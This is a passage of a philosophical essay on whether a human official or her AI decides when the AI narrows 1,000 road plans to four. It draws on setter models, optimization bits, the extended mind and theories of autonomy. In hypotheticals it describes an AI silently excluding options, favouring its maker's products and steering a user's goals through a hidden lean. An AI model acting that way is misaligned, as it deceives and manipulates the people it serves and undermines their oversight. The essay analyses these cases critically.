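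By that test, the power over the road plans probably belongs to the developer or the city, because someone set the weight on local shops, or could find it and change it before the next list. The case that the system holds the power is stronger if it produces thousands of lists a day from patterns that nobody has identified. Even then, its developer could retrain it or switch it off, and so would have power over the lists as a whole without controlling any single one.

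But someone can have power over a decision without being the one who makes it. The developer never weighed lives against journey times in this city and can't explain to the council why this plan was right for the city. So the developer may have influenced the outcome more than the official did and still not have made the decision.

### Adding, comparing and refusing

The official has some obvious defences, and the setter model helps to show how well each would work.

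The official could add her own options, which would remove the setter's monopoly on proposals, the feature Romer and Rosenthal called crucial to the process. A voter who wants 40 can then propose it and get it, but she already knows what she wants to propose. The official knows she wants fewer deaths, but she may not know that removing parking spaces on certain streets would prevent many of them. An experienced traffic engineer would be much more likely to notice that this option was missing.

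Consulting a rival system also removes the monopoly. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition between setters would give voters what they want or leave some of the monopoly power in place. In the example with one voter, the answer depends on what the rivals want. If each wants its own proposal to win, one offers 70, the other offers 60, and they keep undercutting each other until they reach 40. If both want high spending, neither gains by offering less, and they can both stay at 70. Similarly, two AI systems that learned from the same kinds of data might leave out the same plans, in which case consulting both would do little to help the official.

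A rival that only comments on the four plans would leave the monopoly in place. It could still be useful, because people often know less about a new proposal than about the way things are. Lupia (1992) makes that assumption in a model of referendums that also allows for credible endorsements. An adviser the official trusts could warn her that a plan is worse than it looks, but she would need someone to search again to find out what was missing.

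Finally, she could reject the whole list. The setter model already allows for this, which is why the setter stops at 70. Refusing does more for her only if it leads to something better than the fallback of 10. Being able to demand a new proposal would remove the assumption of a single vote, but it may not help her much. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, considered how a setter might exploit a series of elections. For instance, a setter unsure of her limit could offer 80 first, then 70 if she refuses.

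She would do better to find an alternative of her own, so that her fallback is no longer fixed, as it was assumed to be. Suppose she knows an engineer whose plan she values as much as spending of 30. The most she would accept from the setter then falls from 70 to 50, and a setter that knows this will offer no more than 50, even if she never calls the engineer.

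## The view that the decision lies where the search is done

The school board in the setter model already knows which budget it wants and only has to get voters to accept it. When the official's AI starts work, nobody knows which of the 1,000 plans are any good, and the AI has to find out. Some writers on AI argue that the decision is made during this search, because little remains to settle by the time four plans reach the official.

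The idea came up in AI safety as a warning. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* recounts a conversation in which one participant said that the danger lies in "the actual raw difficulty of the search", not in the AI that decides and acts, where people look for it. If so, an AI that only outputs plans may be nearly as dangerous as one that carries them out. Likewise, the official's signature determines who acts, but it can't change what the search found.

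### Counting in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to measure how much a search achieves. Rank all the possible outcomes by some order of preference, and find the share that are at least as good as the one that came about. The smaller the share, the harder the target was to hit:

optimization in bits = −log₂(share of possibilities that rank at least as high as the outcome)

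Each bit halves the share of options that remain, so narrowing them to the best half takes 1 bit and narrowing them to the best 1,024th takes 10. The AI narrows 1,000 plans to four, which takes about 8 bits, and the official picks one of the four, which takes 2. Singling out one plan from 1,000 takes about 10 bits in total, so the AI seems to have done four-fifths of the deciding.

But the official's share depends on how many plans are counted at the start. Suppose the city has 40 junctions and can rebuild each one or leave it alone. That allows 2⁴⁰ plans, or about a trillion. An AI that searched them all and showed the official four would have narrowed the choice by 38 bits. Her share would fall from a fifth to a twentieth, even though her task was the same. The AI's share can also shrink. Yudkowsky observed that people give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them. If any traffic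 engineer would throw out 900 of the 1,000 plans at a glance, the AI might get credit only for narrowing the remaining 100 to four, which is less than 5 bits.

It is also unclear who should get the credit. Yudkowsky pointed out that Deep Blue's programmers built the chess computer once, although the program had to search afresh in every game. The developers of the official's AI could similarly claim some credit for its 8 bits, in her city and in every other city that buys it.

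Some of Yudkowsky's readers complained that the measure ignores how many options a search had to try and how hard the good ones were to reach. He answered that effort was a separate matter. He also accepted that nobody could calculate exact figures for most real problems, and offered the measure as an ideal to compare methods against. *Optimisation Measures* (2023) later looked for a theory of optimization like Claude Shannon's theory of information, but reported evidence that the approach was not fruitful.

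### Whose ranking?

A more serious problem is that the measure requires a preference ordering, and the count of 8 bits used the AI's ordering. The official may rank the plans very differently. In an earlier example, the AI showed her the plan she would have ranked 300th and three that she liked less. If she picks the 300th, then 300 of the 1,000 plans are at least as good by her own ranking, and the outcome scores only 1.7 bits. A plan drawn at random would score 1.4 on average. Together, she and the AI have narrowed the options by 10 bits, but she is hardly better off than if she had chosen at random. This is true whether the AI left out the better plans deliberately or by mistake.

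A simple model shows how much the outcome depends on how closely the AI's ranking of plans matches the official's. Each plan has two numbers, its value to the official and its score from the AI. Both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a typical plan is worth 0 to her and only about one in 740 is worth more than 3. The correlation between the two numbers, r, is 1 if the AI ranks plans exactly as she would, 0 if its ranking is unrelated to hers, and −1 if it ranks them in reverse. The AI shows her the four highest-scoring plans, and she picks the one she values most.

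The top four of 1,000 scores average about 2.9, so the four plans are worth 2.9r to her on average. Their values still vary around that average, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). The best of four draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.03 standard deviations above the middle. This gives:

expected value of her pick ≈ 2.9r + 1.03 × √(1 − r²)

| Correlation r | Average value of the four plans | What her pick adds | Expected value of her pick |
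|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 0.45 | 3.06 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| −0.5 | −1.45 | 0.89 | −0.56 |

The AI does 8 bits of narrowing and the official does 2 in every row, yet the results could hardly be more different. (The formula treats the four scores as equal, so it slightly understates the result when r is high. At r = 1 she would get the best plan of all, worth about 3.2.)

When the AI's standard is close to the official's, her pick adds little. At r = 0.9, she could expect about 2.9 from accepting the top-ranked plan, and an hour comparing the four plans would add roughly 0.2. When r is 0, the AI's 8 bits don't help her, and the whole gain comes from her 2 bits.

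At r = −0.5, she improves on the list's average by about twice as much as she does at r = 0.9, but even a perfect choice among the four plans leaves her with one worse than a random plan. This could happen if the AI scored plans by how few complaints they would attract, and the plans that saved the most lives also annoyed the most people. She breaks even with a random plan at about r = −0.33.

A longer list would protect her somewhat. With ten plans instead of four, the same calculation still gives about 3.1 at r = 0.9, but roughly 0 at r = −0.5. That assumes she can compare ten plans as well as four. She would also need some idea of what plans are usually worth, because four bad plans may look like the best anyone could do. Reading a few dozen of the 1,000 at random would help.

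### When the official makes mistakes too

The model also assumes that the official knows exactly what each plan is worth to her. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias dropped that assumption in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023). In their model, the shared goal of an algorithm and a person is to choose the best item, but each ranks the items with some errors. The algorithm shows its top few and the person picks from them.

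To adapt one of their examples, suppose that rebuilding junctions is the best plan, speed limits are second and cameras are worst. The AI wrongly ranks cameras first, then junctions, then speed limits. The official would rank speed limits first, then junctions, then cameras. The AI shows her its top two, cameras and junctions, and she picks junctions. Neither would have chosen the best plan alone. She chooses it because the AI left out her favourite, and she may never find out that it did.

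Donahue and her co-authors proved that when a person and an algorithm are equally accurate and make independent errors, having the algorithm show the person exactly two items gives a better chance of finding the best one than either has alone. With three items and two shown, the person's accuracy matters more than the algorithm's. Once the algorithm almost always includes the best item, improving it further hardly helps, while improving the person's accuracy helps directly. This gives some support to those who stress the final choice.

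The benefit disappears if the person takes the algorithm's ranking as the truth and departs from it only by mistake. Donahue and colleagues showed that the pair then does worse than the algorithm would alone, however accurate either of them is, because the person adds errors but no information.

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested a similar arrangement with 1,600 people, who fought a wildfire in a computer game on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step an AI determined which burning tiles a player could put out, and the player had to choose one of them. The researchers varied how many tiles the AI left open, which they describe as the level of human agency, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, players could essentially take only the action the AI rated highest, and at 1 they could pick any burning tile.

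Players did best at around 0.1, scoring about 30% better than players with a free choice and 2.3% better than the AI alone. As in the model with a high r, most of the improvement came from the AI's narrowing, and the human pick added a little. But the number of tiles is a poor guide to who decided. The game fixed the goal of saving as much forest as possible, so the AI's narrowing couldn't replace a player's priorities with others. Unlike the official, the players also couldn't reject the AI's selection.

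### Chess players and their computers

Even a small human contribution may not last as AI improves. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes how this happened in "advanced chess", in which people compete with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players below grandmaster level relied mostly on programs, and won many games by choosing well among the moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided games. The programs had become so good that people's errors in choosing moves did more harm than their judgment did good. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

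Gwern tells this story while arguing against Karnofsky's idea that AI should stay a tool that shows its results and leaves the action to people. Part of the argument is economic. If human review takes half the time of a decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed. A competitor that drops the review can go much faster.

The other part is about intelligence. An AI that can act can choose which data to look at, run experiments and ask for whatever it lacks, so it should learn more than one that answers from a fixed set of data. It can also refrain from acting when acting doesn't help. Gwern therefore argues that, given enough experience, it should do at least as well as a tool at everything. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the related claim that AIs behave more like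 agents as developers train them to be more effective.

This forecast has held up well, at least in programming, but it is about which systems will win. It leaves open whether someone who still uses a tool is deciding. The pressure also varies a lot between fields. A stock trader who stops to think for a second may lose the trade, whereas a road plan takes months to carry out, so a day's review adds little delay. A chess player wants nothing from the moves except a win, but the official, if she stops choosing, might give up her say over how to weigh parking spaces against lives.

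### Hard to find and easy to check

When anyone can check the result of a search, it may not matter much who did the searching. One example is the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture says roughly that if such a map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place, then it never sends two distant points to the same place either, and another polynomial map can undo it. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that the conjecture was false. Monash Lens reported in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* that he had found a counterexample using the company's model Fable 5.

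The mathematician Terence Tao explained the result in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The map turns three numbers into three others. A brief calculation shows that it meets the conjecture's condition everywhere. Yet it sends three points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0).

Finding the map was much harder. Meeting the condition requires 1,329 coefficients to cancel, while a general polynomial of the same degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thought it highly unlikely that anyone could find such a map by brute force. Checking the map took so little time that a computer-checked proof, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), is dated the same day as the announcement.

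If a decision belonged to whoever did the difficult search, Fable would have decided that the conjecture is false. That sounds wrong, because nobody decided it. The map passes a test mathematicians had agreed on long before the search began. People did decide what to look for. According to Ramos and colleagues, the announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

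The official has no such test. She can check that the costs in a plan add up, but she cannot confirm with a short calculation that it is the best of 1,000, because that depends on the other 999. The mathematicians do not have this problem, since one counterexample refutes a conjecture no matter how many others exist. Her position would be closer to theirs if she needed only an acceptable plan, such as one that saves at least ten lives a year within a fixed budget. She could then test whatever the AI found against her own requirements, assuming she could trust the estimate of lives saved, and would have less reason to care what it had passed over.

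Mathematicians could also take their time understanding the map after accepting it. Tao rebuilt it by multiplying simple polynomials. A product of three factors splits into one factor and a pair in three different ways, which is why the map sends three points to the same place. He still had no fully satisfying geometric explanation for one step. An official can work out afterwards why a plan was good, but the city may have already dug up the junctions by then.

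### Selection and control

This difference between trying things out on paper and having to live with the result resembles one the AI researcher Abram Demski draws in *Selection vs Control* (2019). A *selection* process can produce any number of candidates, evaluate each one and try again, and only its final output matters. The simplest kind is a filter that accepts some candidates and rejects others. A *control* process gets a single path through the world, and everything it does along the way matters and affects what it can do next. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which can't fly ten routes and keep the best.

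Bits measure selection better than control. We can compare a filter's output with a random candidate because all the candidates are available, but to measure a controller, someone has to judge what would have happened otherwise. So the 8 bits describe the AI's work fairly well (by its own standard), but the 2 bits leave out much of what the official does. The AI compares plans within a model of the city's roads, and its search can be only as good as that model. The official commits the actual city to a plan. She may know that a school will open next year on a road the model treats as quiet, and she can watch the first months of results and change course.

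Selection and control often combine. Demski describes a chess program as a controller, since it plays one game in which every move matters, with a selection process inside it that examines many possible moves. The official and her AI appear to work in a similar way, with her steering and the AI searching. This supports the view that she decides, as long as she does steer. If she also takes every later correction from the same AI, she is no longer the controller either. Demski says he is still somewhat confused about the distinction, and suggests that it may separate two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system.

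### Searching without deciding

An obvious objection to this view is that many things search without deciding anything. A search engine searches a vast number of pages, but the user still chooses what to read. A chess program that helps a student analyse an old game examines far more moves than the student does, but it doesn't decide what the student will play next week. Google Maps compares the routes to a hospital after the user has decided to visit a sick friend there.

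The objection is right that the decision can remain the user's even when the machine does nearly all the narrowing. The driver wants the quickest route, and the program looks for it. If the program works properly, it finds the route she would have chosen with unlimited time and a good map. In the model's terms, r is close to 1 because she and the program use the same simple standard. Chess programs are similar, since the rules define what counts as winning.

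Calling such a program only a tool doesn't help much either. A contributor to *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”, if we taboo the words?* suggests that a tool works out its answer separately from how it presents it, and so doesn't choose its wording for effect. That would protect the official from a persuasive summary, but not from a scoring rule that had already thrown out the parking plans. Yudkowsky, in his *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), called Karnofsky's tool a "planning Oracle", and a planner needs some standard to tell good plans from bad ones.

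Even route-finding can settle things that no user asked about. Gwern notes that countless drivers follow directions from Google Maps and Waze, and that people in Los Angeles and elsewhere complain that these programs make traffic worse. Each driver chose only to take the quickest route, but a rule that handles each trip separately can send thousands of cars past the same houses.

The official's request leaves far more open than a driver's. "Reduce road deaths" does not specify how much delay a saved life is worth, whether serious injuries count, or what may happen to parking. To rank 1,000 plans, the AI has to handle these questions somehow, even if only by ignoring them. If the official has already answered them and the AI applies her answers, her case is like the driver's, and she can call the decision her own even though she did only 2 of the 10 bits of selection. If she hasn't answered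 them, the AI has settled part of the matter for her, and the source of its standard matters more than the number of plans it examined.

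## The view that the person and the AI form one agent

In the views so far, the official and her AI are two parties, and the question is how much of the decision belongs to each. Some philosophers would reject that starting point, because they argue that a person's mind can include things outside her body. If the AI is part of the official's mind, the two are one agent, and the whole decision belongs to that agent.

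Ordinary memory shows why this view is appealing. When someone decides where to have dinner, she may think of four restaurants out of the hundreds in town. Her memory selected those four by a process she can't observe or describe, yet nobody concludes that it made the decision or had power over her. If the AI's four plans reached the official in the same way, the AI's search would be part of the official's own thinking.

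### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can turn a shape 90 degrees in their head, which takes about a second, or on the screen by pressing a button, which takes about 0.3 seconds. Players use the button partly to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argued that if a brain implant did the same job, we would call its work thinking, and that it is hard to say why the button is different. Their *parity principle* holds that when part of the world does something we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the person's thinking.

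Their other main example concerns belief. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, does the same after looking up the address in a notebook he always carries. On Davidson's account, a desire and a belief explain each trip. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto's belief is in the notebook, and that he held it before he looked, just as Inga held hers before she recalled it. Otto uses the notebook for almost everything, so saying that he believes only that the notebook contains the address would add the same extra step to every explanation of what he does.

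Clark and Chalmers listed four features that make the notebook part of Otto's mind:

1. He rarely acts without consulting it when it might be relevant.
2. He can easily get information from it.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.

They doubted that the fourth was essential, and thought that some cases might have no definite answer. They also saw no reason why another person couldn't play the notebook's part. The basketball coach John Wooden rarely remembered a name and relied on his wife to recognize people for him. Clark later applied the idea to chatbots in *Extending minds with generative AI* (2025), arguing that it is human nature to build thinking systems that include non-biological parts.

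### An AI in place of the notebook

The official can easily reach her AI. It sometimes goes offline, but Inga's memory is also unavailable when she sleeps. It is less clear whether the official relies on the AI constantly. If she uses it to choose a road plan twice a year, it is more like a guidebook that Otto opens once, which Clark and Chalmers thought a much weaker case. A programmer who works with an assistant all day is closer to Otto with his notebook.

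Trust is more of a problem. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point to evidence that language models express high confidence whether or not they are right, so users should not accept their output automatically. They conclude that a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". They prefer the earlier term "AI extenders" for systems that add to a person's abilities without requiring automatic trust.

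The trust condition oddly implies that an official who approves the top plan in ten seconds might share a mind with her AI, while one who questions it for a day would not. A blog post, *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, raises a similar problem about ordinary memory, since the condition implies that a memory someone distrusts isn't a memory. A reader replied that Clark and Chalmers never said their conditions were necessary. That seems fair, because people often doubt their memories without disowning them. But then something other than trust has to explain why an AI the official questions is part of her mind when a traffic engineer she questions in the same way is not.

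The AI clearly lacks the fourth feature. Otto wrote down the address because he believed it, whereas the official first sees the summary and the four plans when they appear on her screen. It would be strange to say that she believed a certain junction was dangerous before she read about it. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coined the word "midtended" for hybrid processes of this kind, which fall between creating something intentionally and extending one's mind with an outside resource.

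The Tetris example still applies despite this difficulty, because the player hasn't seen the turned shape before either. But the player can tell at a glance whether the shape fits, and the official can't judge a search of 1,000 plans that way. The weights on lives and journey times are a better candidate for part of her mind, if she chose them herself and the AI stored them. She accepted those weights in the past, and they guide what she does now, as the address guided Otto.

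The company that makes the AI can also change it overnight. Clark and Chalmers thought the mere possibility of tampering did not matter, since a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain. But they left open whether Otto would believe an entry someone else had slipped into his notebook. AI companies make such changes routinely. The official may have access to her system every day and still get a different shortlist in June from the one she would have got in May, without knowing why.

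It may even be unclear which of them extends the other. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, built a chatbot called Digital Andy that answered questions with the help of 58 of Clark's publications. They asked whether those publications served the chatbot's language model as the notebook served Otto. They concluded that they didn't, because a separate app looked up the passages, passed them to the model and collected its answer. The model might just as well have been an extension of the app. (The three did not all agree on how much this mattered.)

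If the official asks the questions and follows up on the answers, the AI contributes to a process that she runs. But if the AI assembles four plans every month and sends them to her to sign, she looks more like a component of its process.

### Processing before thought

Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). In *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking* (2024), Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues proposed adding a "System 0", a layer of AI that processes information before it reaches the other two. Otto has to open his notebook, but an AI overview at the top of a web search has already selected what matters before the reader starts to think about it. The official's two-page summary is a similar selection from the 400 documents.

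Four of the five researchers behind the proposal developed it in *Before You Think* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026). They argue that a resource can be part of a person's mind to a greater or lesser degree, depending partly on how much she relies on it and trusts it, and on how much it has adapted to her. By this standard, an assistant that has learned the official's habits would be part of the official's mind to a greater degree than a system that gives every city the same list.

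Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues also respond to a rival theory from Shaw and Nave (2026), who treat AI as a "System 3" outside the person. In their experiments, most participants who consulted an AI adopted its answers even when these were systematically wrong, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender". Wharton Executive Education (2026) notes that surrender can be rational if the AI is more accurate. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues object that patients defer to doctors in the same way, and that people can't surrender to a part of themselves. "Surrender" does imply two parties, but that doesn't show that the person and the AI are one agent.

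The other theory treats AI as part of people's surroundings. Social media, for example, can shape how millions of people interpret the news without being part of anyone's mind. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues reply that people mostly share their surroundings, whereas AI adapts to each user. This is a real difference, but a good salesman also adapts to each customer and is still part of the customer's surroundings.

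Their evidence doesn't settle the matter either. They cite an experiment in which people made simulated medical diagnoses with a biased AI and continued to show its bias after losing access to it. They take this as a sign that the AI had become part of how the participants thought. But a student can pick up a prejudice from a teacher and keep it for years without the teacher ever having been part of the student's mind. If anything, a bias that persists without the AI suggests that the change was in the person's brain. They also cite evidence that people who habitually use satellite navigation become worse at finding their way without it, but this could be due to lack of practice.

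Some outside researchers doubt that AI has changed its users so deeply. In *Can AI Expand the Human Mind*, published in Communications of the ACM, the cognitive scientist Julian Jara-Ettinger asks whether people who don't use ChatGPT are that different from people who do.

### Outside help and hostile help

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argue that the extended-mind view rests on a confusion between what affects a mind and what belongs to it. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms up, but the bending happens only in the strip. In the same way, a notebook can affect Otto's thinking at every step without being part of it. Clark and Chalmers pointed out that a person who loses the outside resource becomes less capable, as if she had lost part of her brain. But the official would also do worse without her glasses, which are not part of her mind.

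According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Extended Epistemology*, Adams and Aizawa think the missing element is *non-derived content*. They hold that cognition requires representations whose meaning, roughly, doesn't come from anyone's conventions or interpretation. The words "53rd Street" mean something only because people use them in a certain way, while the meaning of Inga's memory supposedly doesn't depend on such conventions. Clark and Chalmers would reply that only the role of the information matters.

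Philosophers disagree about whether anything inside a language model has a meaning of its own. If nothing does, the AI fails this test, as the notebook does. If something does, the AI passes, but it also starts to look like a second thinker, which makes it less obvious why it should be part of the person.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny accepts that human thinking depends heavily on outside help, but he sees the extended mind as an extreme case of a much more common kind of support, called *scaffolding*. Road signs and underground maps support a traveller's thinking without being part of her mind. Parsell (2006) discusses Sterelny's further worry that other people can corrupt information outside the head. A sensible person has to guard against this, so she no longer accepts the information automatically.

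Sterelny also thought that shared resources were fairly safe. Nobody would gain much by altering every underground map to mislead one passenger, but someone could harm Otto by altering his notebook. If so, the tools that most resemble parts of a mind, because one person relies on them and no one else checks them, are also the easiest to turn against their user.

Timms and Spurrett, in *Hostile Scaffolding*, argue that the danger goes well beyond notebooks. They call scaffolding *hostile* if it changes the mental demands of a task in ways that undermine the interests of the person doing it and serve someone else's. Their main example is the slot machine. On an old mechanical machine, a player who watched the reels could learn something about the odds. On many later machines, a random number generator chooses from more positions than the reels show, and a disproportionate share of the hidden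 positions correspond to blanks or small prizes. Suppose each of three reels appears to have 20 positions, one of them a jackpot symbol, but the generator chooses among 60:

apparent chance of a jackpot = (1/20)³ = 1 in 8,000

actual chance of a jackpot = (1/60)³ = 1 in 216,000

The player may reason perfectly well from the reels and still be wrong by a factor of 27.

Casinos also study individual players. One system from 2005 estimated how much each player could lose before giving up, and sent an employee over with vouchers shortly before that point. This backfired because players disliked the interruption, but casinos found less obtrusive methods. Sterelny's point about maps does not reassure here, because the casino controls the whole room and profits from anyone who stays. Timms and Spurrett think phones and apps give companies similar control without a physical venue.

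The official's AI would be hostile scaffolding if its maker also sold traffic cameras and the system favoured camera plans over better ones. The definition doesn't mention intention, so it could also cover a shortlist that protects parking only because past councils did. That shortlist benefits shopkeepers and undermines the official's attempt to save lives.

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues argue that an AI that works against a person can still be part of her, because parts of a mind, such as unconscious prejudices, can also work against the person. They use the term *cognitive colonization* for cases in which an AI becomes part of how someone thinks while serving goals set by outsiders, which the person can't see and would reject on reflection. They offer this as a theoretical idea and accept that no experiment has yet cleanly isolated it.

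They add that a prejudice is "native" to a person because it is in her brain, while an AI joins her mind from outside. But this distinction treats the skull as an important boundary, and Clark and Chalmers had argued that it wasn't one. The official's real complaint would be that she rejects the goal, and she could say that wherever the goal was.

### A group of two

Even if the AI isn't part of the official's mind, the two might form an agent together, as the members of a court or a company arguably do. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), hold that an agent needs some representation of how things are, some motivation to change them, and the capacity to act on both with reasonable consistency.

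Groups can find consistency surprisingly difficult. Suppose three councillors agree to adopt a plan only if it is both safe and affordable:

| | Safe? | Affordable? | Adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First councillor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second councillor | Yes | No | No |
| Third councillor | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's judgments are inconsistent even though each councillor's are consistent. The council could avoid this by voting only on safety and cost and letting those results determine the rest, but it would then adopt a plan that two of its three members oppose. Because a group's judgments can differ from its members' in this way, List and Pettit think a well-organized group can be an agent in its own right.

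The official and her AI have a picture of the roads, an aim and, through the city, the power to act, but consistency is harder for them. Suppose she tells the council that saving lives comes first, while the AI drops every plan that removes parking spaces. The pair then states one priority and acts on another. The conflict will probably go unnoticed if she signs within ten seconds, but if she asks what the AI excluded and has it restore the missing plans, the pair can correct themselves. Her questioning, which made the AI look less like Otto's notebook, therefore makes the pair look more like a group agent.

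In a typical group, the members also share a goal, intend to do their parts, and know this about one another. Zhang and Varshney would say that an AI can't share a goal in this sense, although List and Pettit allow that group agents could arise without such joint intentions. A more practical difficulty is that someone must answer for what the group does. A council can sue a company or dismiss an official, but it can do little to a group made up of a person and an AI, which owns nothing and may last only until the next software contract.

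### If they are one agent

If the official and her AI formed one agent, asking which of them decided would be like asking whether someone acted on reflection or out of habit. The answer might explain the decision, but it wouldn't make it somebody else's. "The system ranked it first" would be no better an excuse than "it was the first thing that came to mind". She would have to answer for the parking rule much as people answer for their own prejudices, which seems harsh if she had no way of discovering the rule.

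Changing the AI would also be more serious. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with the person. A company might then need the user's consent for an overnight update, as a surgeon needs a patient's consent for an operation, even if the update corrected a mistake. In *The ethics of extension*, Stronge (2026) uses the extended mind to ask who should own and control the technology people think with.

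It is hard to see the official's system in this way. The city bought it, hundreds of other cities may use the same model, and her successor will take it over when she leaves. If the city replaced it, she would lose a useful tool but could hardly say anyone had injured her. The idea is much more convincing for a man with Otto's illness whose assistant stores his grandchildren's names and what he has promised them. If a company deleted those records, he would lose things he had chosen to remember and had no other way of recalling.

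## The view that a decision is yours only if its goals are yours

The official wanted fewer road deaths before she opened her AI system, so the views above could be explained without asking whether that goal was her own. But people also use AI to work out what they want. A person who does this might choose carefully from a complete list of options and still have reason to doubt that the decision was hers, because an AI helped form her goal.

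Suppose Joan works for an insurance company and plans to become a physics teacher. She discusses the plan with an AI assistant most evenings for six months. By the end she wants to found a company that makes laboratory kits for schools. She has thought about this change of mind and is glad of it.

An assistant *leans* if it favours one option when several are defensible. There are four possibilities in Joan's case:

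1. The assistant had no lean and treated the two careers evenly.
2. It had an open lean towards founding companies, which it explained to her in the first week.
3. It had a discoverable lean, which it never mentioned but would have described accurately if she had asked.
4. It had a hidden lean, spread over hundreds of small choices about which stories and figures to include. Nobody had measured it, and Joan could not have learned of it.

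In each case she ends up with the same ambition and the same opinion of it.

### Wanting to want something

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) gives the best-known account of what makes a desire someone's own. People have desires about their desires, which Frankfurt called *second-order* desires. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to crave a drug so that he can understand his patients, without wanting the craving to make him take it. Frankfurt was more interested in *second-order volitions*, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act.

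He compared three addicts with equally irresistible cravings. The unwilling addict hates his craving and fights it. Since he sides with his desire to abstain, he can truthfully say that the force moving him is not his own. The wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires wins. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. His will is not free, because the craving would move him whatever he thought of it. But he has made that will his own, and he takes the drug freely.

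Joan wants to found a company, and she wants that ambition to guide what she does, so on Frankfurt's account the ambition is hers in all four cases. Her will might still not have been free. If the assistant had a hidden bias towards business and would have steered her back whenever she drifted towards teaching, she could not have had a different will. She would still have made that will her own, as the willing addict does.

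Frankfurt also mentions a man who admires someone so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves that person, without knowing what it is. Frankfurt sets this case aside as unusual, but it might be less so among people who rely on an assistant for everything. If Joan wanted to want whatever her assistant recommended, she would have endorsed her next goal before knowing what it was, which seems too easy a way to make a goal her own.

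In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Gerald Dworkin (1981) likewise held that people are autonomous when they reflect critically on the influences that motivate them and identify with those influences. But he added that this identification must meet procedural constraints. These would obviously exclude deception. They would probably also exclude the assistant's hidden lean if it affected how Joan judged her own ambitions, for instance because the assistant praised her whenever she sounded like a founder.

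### What makes the endorsement hers

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that second-order volitions are only more desires. If Joan is torn between teaching and business, a desire about those desires is another competitor, and something has to explain why it should win. A third-order desire could endorse it, but that desire would need the same explanation. Frankfurt had already argued that the series can end when a person commits herself decisively, because she has then decided that no further question remains. Watson thought this was either an arbitrary refusal to go on or an admission that commitment makes a desire her own, in which case higher-order desires are not fundamental.

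Watson's own account depends on the difference between wanting something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racket, yet see no value in doing so. A person's values are the aims and principles that she would say, in "a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", make up a good and defensible life. She acts freely when her values determine what she does. Watson also thought that people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, rather than which of their desires they would like to be moved by.

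Watson warned that a desire can colour someone's judgment for as long as it lasts, so six months of encouragement might have left Joan excited about the company without convincing her that it would be a better life. She could test this by not using the assistant for a month and seeing whether she still thought the company would be better. Watson also noted that upbringing can leave a person averse to divorce even though she sees no reason to stay married. Joan might feel embarrassed by a teacher's salary only because the assistant kept mentioning it. But if her judgment hasn't changed after the month, the goal is hers on Watson's account, whatever the assistant did.

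A lasting judgment can still have been implanted, however. In his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, the philosopher Alfred Mele described Ann, who works very hard at philosophy because of values she developed herself, and her easy-going colleague Beth. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, so he has brainwashers give her Ann's values. Beth now wants to work all day, approves of wanting to, and thinks such a life is best for her. If all that matters is what is in their minds now, Beth's values are as much her own as Ann's, which most people find hard to accept.

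One reply is that Beth must lack something, such as the ability to reflect critically on her new values. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, answers that the brainwashers could leave this ability intact. They need only make the new values so central that she uses them to judge everything else. An assistant might have a similar but much weaker effect if it changed Joan's idea of a successful life and she then used that idea to assess teaching.

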